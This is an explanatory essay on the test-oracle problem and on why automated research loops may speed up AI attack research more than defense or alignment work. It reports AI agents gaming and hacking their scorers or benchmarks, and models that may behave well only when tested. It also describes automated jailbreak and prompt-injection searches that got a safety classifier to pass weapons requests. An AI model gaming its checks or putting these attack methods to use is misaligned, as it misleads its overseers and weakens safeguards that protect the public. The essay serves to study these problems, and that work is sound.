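# Which AI Alignment and Defense Questions Can Be Checked Automatically

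## The oracle problem and automated research

To test a program, a person runs it on some input and decides whether the output is right. This is easy for a program that squares numbers, because an input of 7 should give 49. But if a program estimates how much ice a glacier will lose over the next eighty years, the tester has no way to tell whether the estimate is correct, no matter how often they run it. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle, or oracle, is any procedure that decides whether a result is correct. It may be a few lines of code, a reference table or a person who knows the answer.

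The oracle problem now matters beyond software testing because AI agents (language models that can write code, run it and act on the results) have begun to carry out experiments without a human in between. An agent that can try a hundred ideas overnight needs a way to check which ones worked, and only some research questions come with one. This matters in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, where some researchers look for ways to break AI systems and others try to make them trustworthy. If agents can check their own results in only one of these kinds of work, automation may advance the two at very different speeds.

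### Oracles and non-testable programs

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that draws on 694 publications, credits the computer scientist William Howden with introducing the term "test oracle" in 1978. It formally defines an oracle as a partial function D that takes a record of what the tester did to the program and how the program responded. D returns true or false for some records and no verdict for others. The survey also defines an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which gives the right answer for every test. Nobody has G except for trivial programs, but it is the standard for judging a real oracle, which can err by accepting a wrong result (a false pass) or rejecting a right one (a false fail). Complexity theorists use "oracle" in an unrelated sense, as do some writers on AI, who mean a system that only answers questions.

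In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker, then at New York University, challenged testers' common assumption that they can tell whether a program's output is correct. She called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if an oracle is possible in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Such a program can still run, but the tester has no practical way to check its output. Weyuker described three kinds of non-testable programs.

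Some programs are written because nobody knows the answer they are meant to find. Much research is done for the same reason.

Other programs produce more output than anyone can check, even where a person could check any single line. Automated research would soon have this problem. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that ten thousand AI research agents working in parallel would write about 10<sup>12</sup> tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time read roughly 10<sup>8</sup> words a day.

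In Weyuker's remaining case, the tester has an oracle but misunderstands what the program ought to do, and so compares its output with the wrong specification. Engineers guard against this by separating verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, applies the same distinction to AI. One of its examples is a chatbot that learns from users' approval. The developer wanted a helpful assistant but specified an agreeable one, so the chatbot can pander to each user's opinions.

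### The research loop

In a research loop, an AI agent, or a group of them, runs repeated experiments, and no person reads the results between rounds. The agent proposes a change, such as a new setting in the code that trains a model, then writes the code for the change and runs it. A scorer, usually a separate program, measures the result and returns a number. If the number is better than the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the change. The agent can see the record of earlier attempts when it proposes the next change.

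In *autoresearch*, a very small loop of this kind, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) set an agent to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. The agent may edit anything in the file that holds the model and its training procedure, but it may not change the file that prepares the data and contains the evaluation. A human writes and revises a third file, which gives the agent instructions in plain language. Every run trains the model for exactly five minutes. The evaluation then computes bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text outside its training data, so lower is better. Because this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, the agent can redesign the model freely and still compare versions fairly. At about twelve runs an hour, the loop can complete about a hundred experiments overnight.

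Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, described a longer session in which the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11 percent faster. About 97 percent of the experiments yielded nothing worth keeping. That rate would be poor for a human researcher, but it is fine for an automated loop because each failure took only five minutes of machine time and required no human attention.

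AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, runs the same cycle on harder problems (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that can be changed, and an evaluation function *h* that maps any candidate solution to one or more numbers, where higher is better. The system draws an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. Language models reply with a set of edits. The system applies the edits, runs *h* on the new program, and stores the program and its scores in the database for later rounds. The function *h* can be very simple. If the problem is to find the largest graph (a network of points and links) with a certain property, *h* builds the candidate graph, checks the property and returns the size.

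AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or square tables, of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years and followed from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Such a procedure is hard to find, but checking it takes only routine algebra, multiplying everything out and seeing whether the terms match. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

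### The scorer as an oracle

A scorer checks the results of a research loop, much as an oracle checks the outputs of software under test. Software engineers worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, as Barr and colleagues recount, but those advances don't help anyone check the outputs. A tool that produces a million test cases is of little use to a tester who must grade them by hand. Similarly, language models have made research ideas and code easy to produce, but a research loop can benefit from them only as fast as something grades the results.

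The more attempts a search needs, the less computing it can spend on grading each one. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, went through millions of language-model outputs, so each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. It still requires automatic evaluation, which Novikov and colleagues call both a limitation and an advantage. They kept to mathematics, computer science and system optimization because a program can usually grade solutions in those fields. Tasks that require manual experiments are outside the system's scope.

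An inaccurate scorer can do more damage than a slow one, because the loop keeps whatever scores well and so can build on any error in the scorer. Suppose an edit in Karpathy's set-up put some of the evaluation text into the training data. The bits per byte would fall and the agent would keep the edit, but the model would be no better on unfamiliar text. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

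For this reason some builders of loops now test the scorer before they trust it, which software testers would call testing the oracle. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a system with an autonomous mode, in which an agent picks an open problem and writes a verifier for it. The system first runs the verifier on at least four cases with known outcomes, including both valid cases and cases it must reject. A fresh agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier will accept, and the system replays every such exploit. A third agent judges the best solution using the problem statement but never sees the verifier, so the verifier's mistakes don't influence its judgment.

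Karpathy generalized broadly from his own small case, writing that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or has a more efficient stand-in. Some critics answered that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that had automated the search for good model designs for years. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker than a language model, which writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. The dispute is about what proposes the changes, and both approaches need a score to evaluate them.

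Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field. AutoML, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and automated theorem proving all pair a generator with an automatic check, and they argue that a discovery is trustworthy when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, decides whether it counts. They found much less external checking outside those examples. Nine systems in their sample close the whole loop from idea to result and back. They class seven as mechanical re-runs, and an eighth rests on its developers' claim without an outside check. Only one had external validation inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents. The sample is small, and they advise reading their more interpretive figures as directional.

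People have to grade research that no program can grade. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the researchers who had written those submissions reviewed the agents' papers. These reviewers were about as well qualified as an oracle could be, but they could not have returned twelve verdicts an hour overnight.

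### Five kinds of safety research

*Attack research* is the search for ways to make an AI system do what its developers tried to prevent. A typical result is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse to give. Another is a prompt injection, text planted in a web page or email that takes control of an agent when the agent reads it.

*Defense research* tries to build systems that withstand such attacks, for instance by training a model to refuse or by filtering its inputs and outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) treats attack and defense as two halves of one field, adversarial machine learning, and uses the term "robustness" for the property defenders want. It adds that most existing defenses are based on what has seemed to work in practice, without the kind of proof that cryptographers can often give.

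*Alignment training* changes the model itself so that it behaves as its developers intend, usually by rewarding some responses and discouraging others. Many definitions of alignment also cover an AI's goals and values. But as the Singapore AI Safety Institute points out, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice most of the work concerns behavior.

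A language model is a very large collection of numbers that no one wrote by hand. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside it, and aims to explain which computations produce a given answer. One hope is to use it to detect when a model asserts something it internally represents as false.

*Value alignment* is the question of what the intended behavior should be and who should decide. A perfect method for making models behave as intended would not answer it. The Singapore document calls people's disagreement about this fundamentally unsolvable, but also points to procedures, such as voting, that many people accept as a fair way to settle differences.

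### The argument for a lopsided speed-up

If research loops need oracles, and oracles are easier to supply for some of these kinds of research than for others, then automation should help those kinds more. The closest published statement of this idea is Lermen's, though it compares alignment research with research on capabilities (what AI systems are able to do). Capability research has benchmarks with known answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the strongest public model scored around 20 percent when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several models passed 85 percent by early 2026. Lermen argues that a model can't fake a high score on a test of ability, but a model that recognizes a test of its conduct may behave well only during the test. Properties such as honesty or a willingness to accept correction are also hard to define. Lermen concludes that automation might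 speed up capabilities, including dangerous ones such as cyberattacks, much more than it speeds up alignment.

Joe Carlsmith's earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, starts from the related worry that making very powerful AI safe may take an enormous amount of work, while AI that improves AI could leave little time for it. Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to automate the safety work too, despite the many ways that could fail.

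Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why the checking is so difficult. They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on the right answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree on it. Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks because researchers can't safely find out whether a deployed model will take a harmful action by putting a powerful system where it could do serious damage. They therefore measure proxies, quantities that stand in for the property they care about, and must then judge how much they can infer from them.

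Lermen draws a line between capabilities and alignment. Safety research has a similar divide between attacks and most other work. In the argument below, an oracle is practical if the loop can consult it at every attempt, and reliable if its verdicts match the ground truth. Work is "attack-like" if a program can confirm its success as readily as it can confirm a successful attack. The second and third premises leave out alignment training because some of its targets are easy to measure and others are not.

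1. Research loops advance fastest where a cheap and reliable oracle exists. Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve are the obvious cases, and *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attack research, cites several benchmarks on which agents have made substantial progress toward well-defined objectives.
2. Attack research has such an oracle. The attacker runs the attack and looks at whether the forbidden behavior occurred.
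3. Defense research, interpretability and value alignment mostly lack one. A defense has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet, a plausible explanation of a model's workings may be false, and people do not agree on how an AI should behave.
4. Therefore, research loops will speed up attack-like work far more than they speed up the rest of AI safety research.

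## Kinds of oracle and how they fail under search

That argument depends on what can serve as an oracle and how often it is right, and both vary widely between kinds of research. An oracle that works well on single programs may still work badly in a research loop, which runs thousands of candidates through the same check and keeps only those that pass.

### Four classes of oracle

Barr and colleagues classify oracles by where their knowledge of correct behavior comes from. A *specified* oracle compares what a program does with an explicit statement of what it should do. The statement may be an assertion, a condition that a programmer writes into the code and the computer checks as it runs, such as that a list is in order after sorting. It may also be a general law. One early system tested stacks, collections of data in which the last item added is the first removed, with the rule that adding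 an item and then removing it leaves the stack unchanged unless it was already full. In AI research, the algebra that confirmed AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication procedure was a specified oracle. So is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. But even a proof assistant checks only what somebody wrote down, so, as Ding and colleagues point out, it can confirm a formal statement without showing that the statement captures the conjecture the mathematician had in mind.

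A *derived* oracle takes its standard from another source, such as documentation, an older version of the program or another program that does the same job. In regression testing, engineers run the old and new versions on the same inputs and treat any unintended difference as a fault. AI researchers do much the same with GPU kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on graphics processors. In KernelBench, a benchmark used in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents write faster replacements for existing routines, and a program compares each replacement's numerical output with the original's.

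An *implicit* oracle checks for blatant faults that would be wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash or a memory leak, so the tester doesn't need to know what the program is for. This makes fuzzing possible, where a tool feeds a program random inputs and checks whether it crashes. An implicit oracle can also catch a training run that stops with an error message or whose loss becomes "not a number". Implicit oracles are easy to use but weak, and people can mistake them for something stronger. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) gives an example from its author's own work. The tool under test had to refuse forged evidence, but the test counted any run that ended with an error code as a correct refusal, so an unrelated crash would also have passed.

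When none of these exists, a person has to decide. A *human* oracle may be a tester who reads a program's output or a researcher who reviews a paper that an agent wrote. Much of the research on human oracles tries to reduce their work, for example by cutting redundant steps from test cases or by generating text inputs that resemble real words, which people judged faster and more accurately. Barr and colleagues note that one could argue human oracles are simply correct, if correctness is a matter of human judgment. This seems wrong for a sorting routine, whose output is either in order or not, but it is harder to dismiss when the question is whether an answer was polite.

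In the survey, 317 publications concern specified oracles, 245 derived oracles and 76 implicit oracles. Only 56 address what to do when there is no automatic oracle.

The survey appeared before language models could grade anything, and an AI judge doesn't fit neatly into its classes because it does a human oracle's job but costs little more than an automated one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing, includes two uses of a model that are worth separating. A model may write a check, which people can then read, correct and run again with the same result, or the model's own opinion may serve as the check.

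Ding and colleagues rank checks by how hard they are to influence. Proof assistants come first, then executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Citations to sources follow, then learned verifiers (models trained to grade), human experts, agreement among agents and, at the bottom, a model's unaided judgment. A quick automatic test outranks a careful expert because a persuasive paper can mislead the expert. The order is debatable in places. For example, it puts learned verifiers above human experts, even though Ding and colleagues describe these verifiers as open to gaming. But they make a useful point about systems that combine several checks. An agent that designs computer chips may face a hidden executable test of the circuit's behavior, while only a model's opinion supports its claims about layout quality. Readers who see that the circuit passed may then trust the layout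 more than they should.

### False passes and false fails

Barr and colleagues call an oracle D *sound* with respect to the ground truth G if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*) for any test record *a*, meaning that everything it accepts is correct. It is *complete* if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything that is correct. A false pass breaks soundness, and a false fail breaks completeness. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but in general an oracle can't have both.

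Authors name these errors inconsistently. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, wrong work that the check accepts is a "false positive". In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents in economic theory, a wrong claim that gets through is a "false negative". The name depends on whether "positive" means the work is right or the check found a fault. Cem Kaner's essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* avoids this ambiguity by calling a false pass a "miss" and a false fail a "false alarm".

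False fails often come from checks that are too strict about format. A common grader for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), this grader marks many correct solutions wrong because they phrase the answer differently.

False passes usually come from what the oracle doesn't check. Kaner's essay describes a program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, but takes ten hours. An oracle that checks only the sum accepts the program. Programming contests have a subtler version of this problem because they judge each entry on a fixed set of test cases. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) shows a wrong program that passes every test case but fails on an input outside the set.

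*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) concludes that real oracles are rarely sound, and argues that an oracle can only be rated together with the programs and tests it is used with. In one example, a small program should read a number and output it one step later, but doubles it by mistake. If every test lasts one step, the output is still the initial zero, so an oracle that checks only outputs never finds the fault. An oracle that also inspects the program's internal memory is certain to find it if the tests cover every possible input. When the tests last two steps, the same output-only oracle finds the fault for 99 of the 100 possible first inputs.

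Some recent studies have counted the errors in the checks used on AI agents' work. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), between 0.7 and 2.3 percent of the tests that an AI verifier wrote were wrong, mostly because they demanded something that the specification left open. The code that ran the tests was a bigger problem because it reported every test of one type as a failure. The researchers noticed only when an agent rejected the evidence that its software had failed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 defects in its own checks, of which 24 were false fails and only 2 were false passes. False passes may be undercounted, because false fails tend to be discovered when whoever did the work objects, and nobody has a reason to object to a false pass.

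### Pseudo-oracles and metamorphic relations

A tester who can't work out the right output can still compare one output with another. Weyuker and a colleague proposed doing this with a pseudo-oracle, a second program that a separate team writes for the same task, perhaps in a different programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input, and if their outputs differ, at least one is wrong. With more than two programs, the tester can accept the most common output if enough of the programs produce it.

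Agreement between independent programs is weaker evidence than it may appear, because they can share a mistake. AI models are especially likely to do so if they learned from much the same text. *Theorist Toolbox* warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if the model that proposed it and the model that checked it both judged it correct. In the worst case, the oracle is calibrated against the same program that produced its reference answers. The two then agree perfectly, and an error can go unnoticed indefinitely. Disagreement, however, can reveal an error in the oracle as well as in a program. When several separately generated programs agree with each other but not with the oracle, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends investigating the oracle.

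A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Checking it requires only one program. For example, sin *x* = sin(π − *x*) for every angle *x*. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7, but if a program returns 0.64 for 0.7 and 0.61 for π − 0.7, at least one output is wrong. Formally, the rule is R<sub>in</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) ⇒ R<sub>out</sub>(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *f*(*x*<sub>n</sub>)), with at least two inputs. In the sine example, R<sub>in</sub> is *x*<sub>2</sub> = π − *x*<sub>1</sub>, and R<sub>out</sub> is *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>).

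Such a relation can expose an error but cannot prove a program correct. Every correct sine program satisfies it, but so do many wrong ones, including a program that returns zero for every input and one that computes *x*(π − *x*), which gives about 2.47 at π/2, where the sine is 1. Adding a second relation, sin(−*x*) = −sin *x*, rules out *x*(π − *x*), but a program that returns twice the sine satisfies both. In the terms above, an exact metamorphic relation is a complete but unsound oracle.

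Metamorphic testing is attractive because one relation can serve for millions of automatically generated tests, and nobody has to label the right answers (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). That suits language models, whose answers can be acceptable in many forms. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. If someone changes "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", the label should stay the same.

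*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models that are now old. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and judging the sentiment of a sentence. On average, the models violated a relation in 18 percent of tests. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and judged about 60 percent to be real faults. They drew equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so this figure describes a typical combination and may differ from the share among all violations.

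The other 40 percent or so were false fails, which happen because relations between sentences are only approximate. An exact relation, such as the one for sines, can't produce them. A program meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which changed the question's meaning. A model's answer to how Charles I and Charles II were related might be "son" one time and "successor" the next. Both are right, but the comparison software counted them as different.

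False passes were common too. Cho and colleagues could identify them because they knew the right answers to the original questions, which someone using the method in practice would not. When the original answer was wrong, the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of cases, because a model that gets a question wrong often gets the altered version wrong in the same way. The verdicts were also unstable, and only 28 percent of the tests that failed the first time failed in all ten runs. A tester can tolerate this, but a research loop that is free to retry would soon get a pass.

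### What a search does to an oracle

Suppose a research loop proposes 1,000 candidate methods, of which 10 are real improvements. The oracle passes 90 percent of the real improvements, so it accepts 9. It also passes 5 percent of the 990 useless methods, or about 50, so about 15 percent of the accepted methods are real improvements. If the oracle instead passed 0.1 percent of the useless methods, it would accept about one of them, and about 90 percent of the accepted methods would be real improvements.

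In general, if a share *p* of the candidates is good, and the oracle passes a share *s* of the good ones and *f* of the bad ones, then the share of accepted candidates that are good is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When good candidates are rare, the share of passing candidates that are real improvements depends mostly on whether *f* is much smaller than *p*. In the example, eliminating false fails, so that all 10 real improvements pass, raises that share only from 15 percent to 17. Cutting the false-pass rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises it to nearly half. False passes are also more serious than missed good ideas, because the loop builds on what passes and will soon produce other good ideas.

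If an agent keeps trying until something passes, extra attempts make a pass more likely but don't make it more likely to be right, because the formula for how often a pass is right doesn't include the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that the false passes of unit tests (short tests of single pieces of code) limit how accurate this strategy can be. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which summarizes their work, reports that they often found a small number of attempts to be best. One reason is that the first few attempts solve the easy problems. Later passes come mainly from problems that the model hardly ever gets right, and most of these passes are false.

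A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. In the example, another oracle with the same error rates would leave about 8 real methods and 2 or 3 useless ones, so about three-quarters of the survivors would be real. Barr and colleagues note that a tester can reach any desired level of confidence even with an oracle only somewhat better than a coin toss, by consulting it often enough. This too assumes that the errors are independent, so repeating the check doesn't help against a trick that fools the judge every time.

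#### The luck of the best candidate

Many oracles return a score, and the loop keeps the candidate with the highest one. Suppose 150 methods all have zero true effect, and each score contains some random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best method will score about 2.6 standard errors (the typical size of the random error) above zero by luck alone. A single useless method, chosen in advance, would score that high about once in 200 trials, and many researchers would take such a score as strong evidence that the method works.

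On a test of 1,000 questions that a model answers correctly about half the time, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the luckiest useless method would appear to raise the score by about 4 points. In practice, methods are usually tested on the same questions, so their errors are less independent, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

The remedy is to measure the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it, which brings its expected score back to zero. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for AI agents. The agents submitted whichever solution scored best on their own validation data. If they had submitted the one that scored best on the hidden test, the share of competitions in which they won medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher.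 Some of that gap is luck, because a solution picked for its score on the hidden test benefits from chance on that test. But the gap does show that the solution with the best validation score was often not the best one the agents had.

#### Reward hacking

Retesting on a fresh sample of questions corrects for luck, but not for a flaw in the check itself. A candidate that scores well because of such a flaw will score well again on the next run. This kind of reward hacking requires no intention to cheat, since even a loop that generates changes at random can produce one that exploits the flaw.

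A check's average false-pass rate can be a poor guide to how it performs under search. A check that wrongly accepts one candidate in a million is excellent for candidates drawn at random, but if a search finds that one candidate, every later candidate that builds on it may also pass wrongly. Ordinary software bugs are different because the programmers who introduced them were not trying to get past the tests.

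*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measured how many wrong answers a grader can accept because of a small programming mistake. The researchers wrote deliberately faulty graders for three tasks and tested them on automatically generated wrong answers. The mathematics grader accepted any response in which the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer, and it passed 83 percent of the wrong ones. A grader for requests that a model sends to other software passed 87 percent, and one for computer code passed 56 percent. Strict versions of all three graders passed none. The wrong answers were meant to probe such weaknesses, so these rates don't measure how often a model would find them.

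Holes also appear by accident. One task in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* was to write a program that simulates fluid flow, which normally means dividing space into a grid and computing the flow from cell to cell. A 134-line program with no grid got full marks. It evaluated formulas printed in the task description and always reported zero for the quantity that should have revealed errors.

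An agent that can write code may also be able to read the scorer or even edit it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studies loops where this is possible and finds that the hacks are often multi-step programs. Still, selection by score doesn't always make hacking worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a loop repeatedly rewrote a research agent's own code and kept the versions with the best grades. On kernel tasks not used in the selection, the original agent hacked the benchmark at a rate of 55 percent, a later version at 39 percent, and an even later one at 32 percent, which is still high. The researchers could not say which rewrites had caused the improvement.

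He and colleagues propose a more general safeguard, borrowed from fuzzing. Because a random input hardly ever crashes a program, fuzzing tools also record which parts of the code each input reached, and they use this record, called coverage, to choose the next input. Only a crash or a similar violation counts as a bug. He and colleagues recommend that research loops likewise use one easily computed signal to guide the search and a separate, protected test to decide what counts as a discovery. Many current systems use a single score for both. The proposal can't fix a loop whose guiding signal misleads the search, but it can keep the loop from reporting false discoveries. The evidence so far is thin. He and colleagues offer one worked example, which they describe as an existence proof, not an evaluation.

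The example comes from a benchmark of simulated worlds in which an agent must discover the laws of physics. In an earlier run, the agent had experimented only under mild conditions, where a wrong law and the right one give the same results. Its law predicted every held-out trajectory to within the measurement noise, but the agent had named the wrong force. The law would have passed if the benchmark had graded only the predictions, but it also graded the agent's explanation.

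### Questions to ask of any check

These failures suggest five questions, which apply to any kind of research that someone might want to hand to a loop.

- What is the ground truth? For a sorting routine it is plain. For a fluid simulation it exists but may be out of reach, and for some questions people may disagree about whether there is one.
- How often does the check pass wrong results? The answer means little until one compares it with the share of candidates that are right. A false-pass rate of 5 percent is tolerable if half of them are good and ruinous if one in a hundred is.
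- What does a check cost, and how long does it take? Karpathy's loop gets a verdict in about five minutes. A human reviewer may need days, and some effects take years to appear.
- Can the searcher game it? The danger is greatest when the agent can read or change the check, or when the check is itself a model that the right wording can sway.
- Does a pass carry over to the case that matters? The improvements from Karpathy's loop did carry over to a larger model. The physics agent's law held under mild conditions and would have failed under harsher ones.

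## Attack research: one example is enough

An attack researcher usually claims that some input makes a system do what its developers tried to prevent. If M(*x*) is the system's behavior on input *x*, and F is true of forbidden behavior, the claim is that F(M(*x*)) holds for at least one *x*. A single such *x*, which logicians call a witness, proves the claim.

A witness settles the question no matter how it was found, even if ten thousand badly reasoned attempts failed first. People can also run it again, so they don't have to trust the loop's score. If the oracle passes too many candidates, people can retest them, which usually takes far less work than finding them did. A search that finds nothing is much less informative, because it may just have been a poor search.

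### Crashes as witnesses

An input that crashes a program is the plainest proof that the program has a flaw. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on crashes when it had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unknown security flaws in open-source software. The search focused on memory corruption, in which a program damages the contents of its own memory. Many such errors crash the program, and standard tools called sanitizers catch others that don't. Logic errors are harder to confirm because the program keeps running and someone has to know what it should have done.

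The model found more than 500 unknown flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), and either Anthropic's staff or an outside researcher confirmed each one. These checks were needed because models sometimes report bugs that don't exist, which wastes the time of the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A crash shows that a bug is real, but not that it's serious, so Anthropic also had Claude criticize its own findings, remove duplicates and rank the rest again.

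This human checking can quickly become the slowest step. Claude reported a memory flaw in the Firefox browser after examining it for twenty minutes. One researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, two more confirmed it, and the team filed a report with a proposed fix. By then, Anthropic says, Claude had found fifty more possible flaws. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD. Anthropic reports that the model found nearly all the flaws described in its announcement without human steering.

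### Exercises and real defenses

Some attacks on AI models are as easy to check as whether a program crashed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 75 defenses against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. The agent receives the paper and code for a defense and must produce images that defeat it. A program then computes the classifier's accuracy on those images. That accuracy is the quantity researchers in this field try to change, whereas most benchmarks measure a stand-in for the task people care about.

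Of the 75 defenses, 51 were real research code. The other 24 were published defenses rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyze. In July 2025, four months after the first version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues published better results with newer models.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2025) | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on real defenses (March 2025) | 54% | 21% |
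| Claude Opus 4 (July 2025) | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents (July 2025) | 87% | 37% |

The oracle was the same for both groups of defenses, so it can't explain the gap between them. The real defenses had messier, less well documented code than the exercises. Even the researchers got the defenses from only 46 of 211 suitable papers to run, and they gave up on most of the others after a few hours' work. A perfect oracle lets an agent recognize a successful attack, but the agent still needs the skill to produce one. That skill was growing quickly. Opus 4 was hardly better than the older Sonnet on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defenses. These scores are now a poor guide to what agents can do.

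A successful attack also proves only that the version tested is weak. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings, so breaking the benchmark's copy doesn't always mean the original is broken.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, first released in March 2026, agents wrote general algorithms that search for attack inputs, instead of attacking one defense at a time. They started with a library of 33 published methods and their results, and a script scored each new method using a fixed amount of compute. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the runs.

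The researchers chose an exact target output for the attacked model and scored each attack by the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that output. A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce it. This score did not depend on anyone's opinion of what is harmful. Because the loss falls gradually as an attack improves, an agent can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Computing the loss and using the resulting methods both require full access to the model, so an outsider couldn't use the methods directly on a model whose developer keeps its internals private.

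In one experiment the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for other models. An attack succeeded if this model labeled a dangerous request as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Methods from two independent runs of the loop succeeded on 75 and 80 percent of these, compared with 47.5 percent for the best earlier method.

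Those two figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers reported the version from each run that did best on the same 40 requests. But the 47.5 percent is also the best of many methods, and luck is unlikely to produce a gap of about 30 points twice. The held-out requests were essential because the leading older methods had a lower loss than the agent's on the single training request, and would have ranked first if tested on that request alone.

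In the other main experiment, the targets were random sequences of ten tokens. Such sequences have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss should reflect a better algorithm. The agent developed its methods on three small models in turn. The researchers then used these methods, without further development, for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist such attacks. An attack succeeded if the model printed the word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 new instructions, the best agent-written methods succeeded every time, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier method, even after conventional AutoML software had tuned it.

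This is stronger evidence than the first experiment, because neither the model nor the task was used to develop the methods. However, the advantage varied by model. On new random targets, the best agent-written methods had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned older method. But several older methods did better on one of the five, Llama-2-7B.

#### Where the gains came from

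Most progress came from combining parts of published methods and tuning their settings. Most versions changed only settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stalled search moving again.

The researchers also ran the loop with only one earlier method in the library. The agents still had internet access, but nobody told them to look for other methods. Claude's best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Claude found another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the settings of the one it had. The loop therefore needed both a good oracle and years of human work to draw on, which attack research has but a newer field may not.

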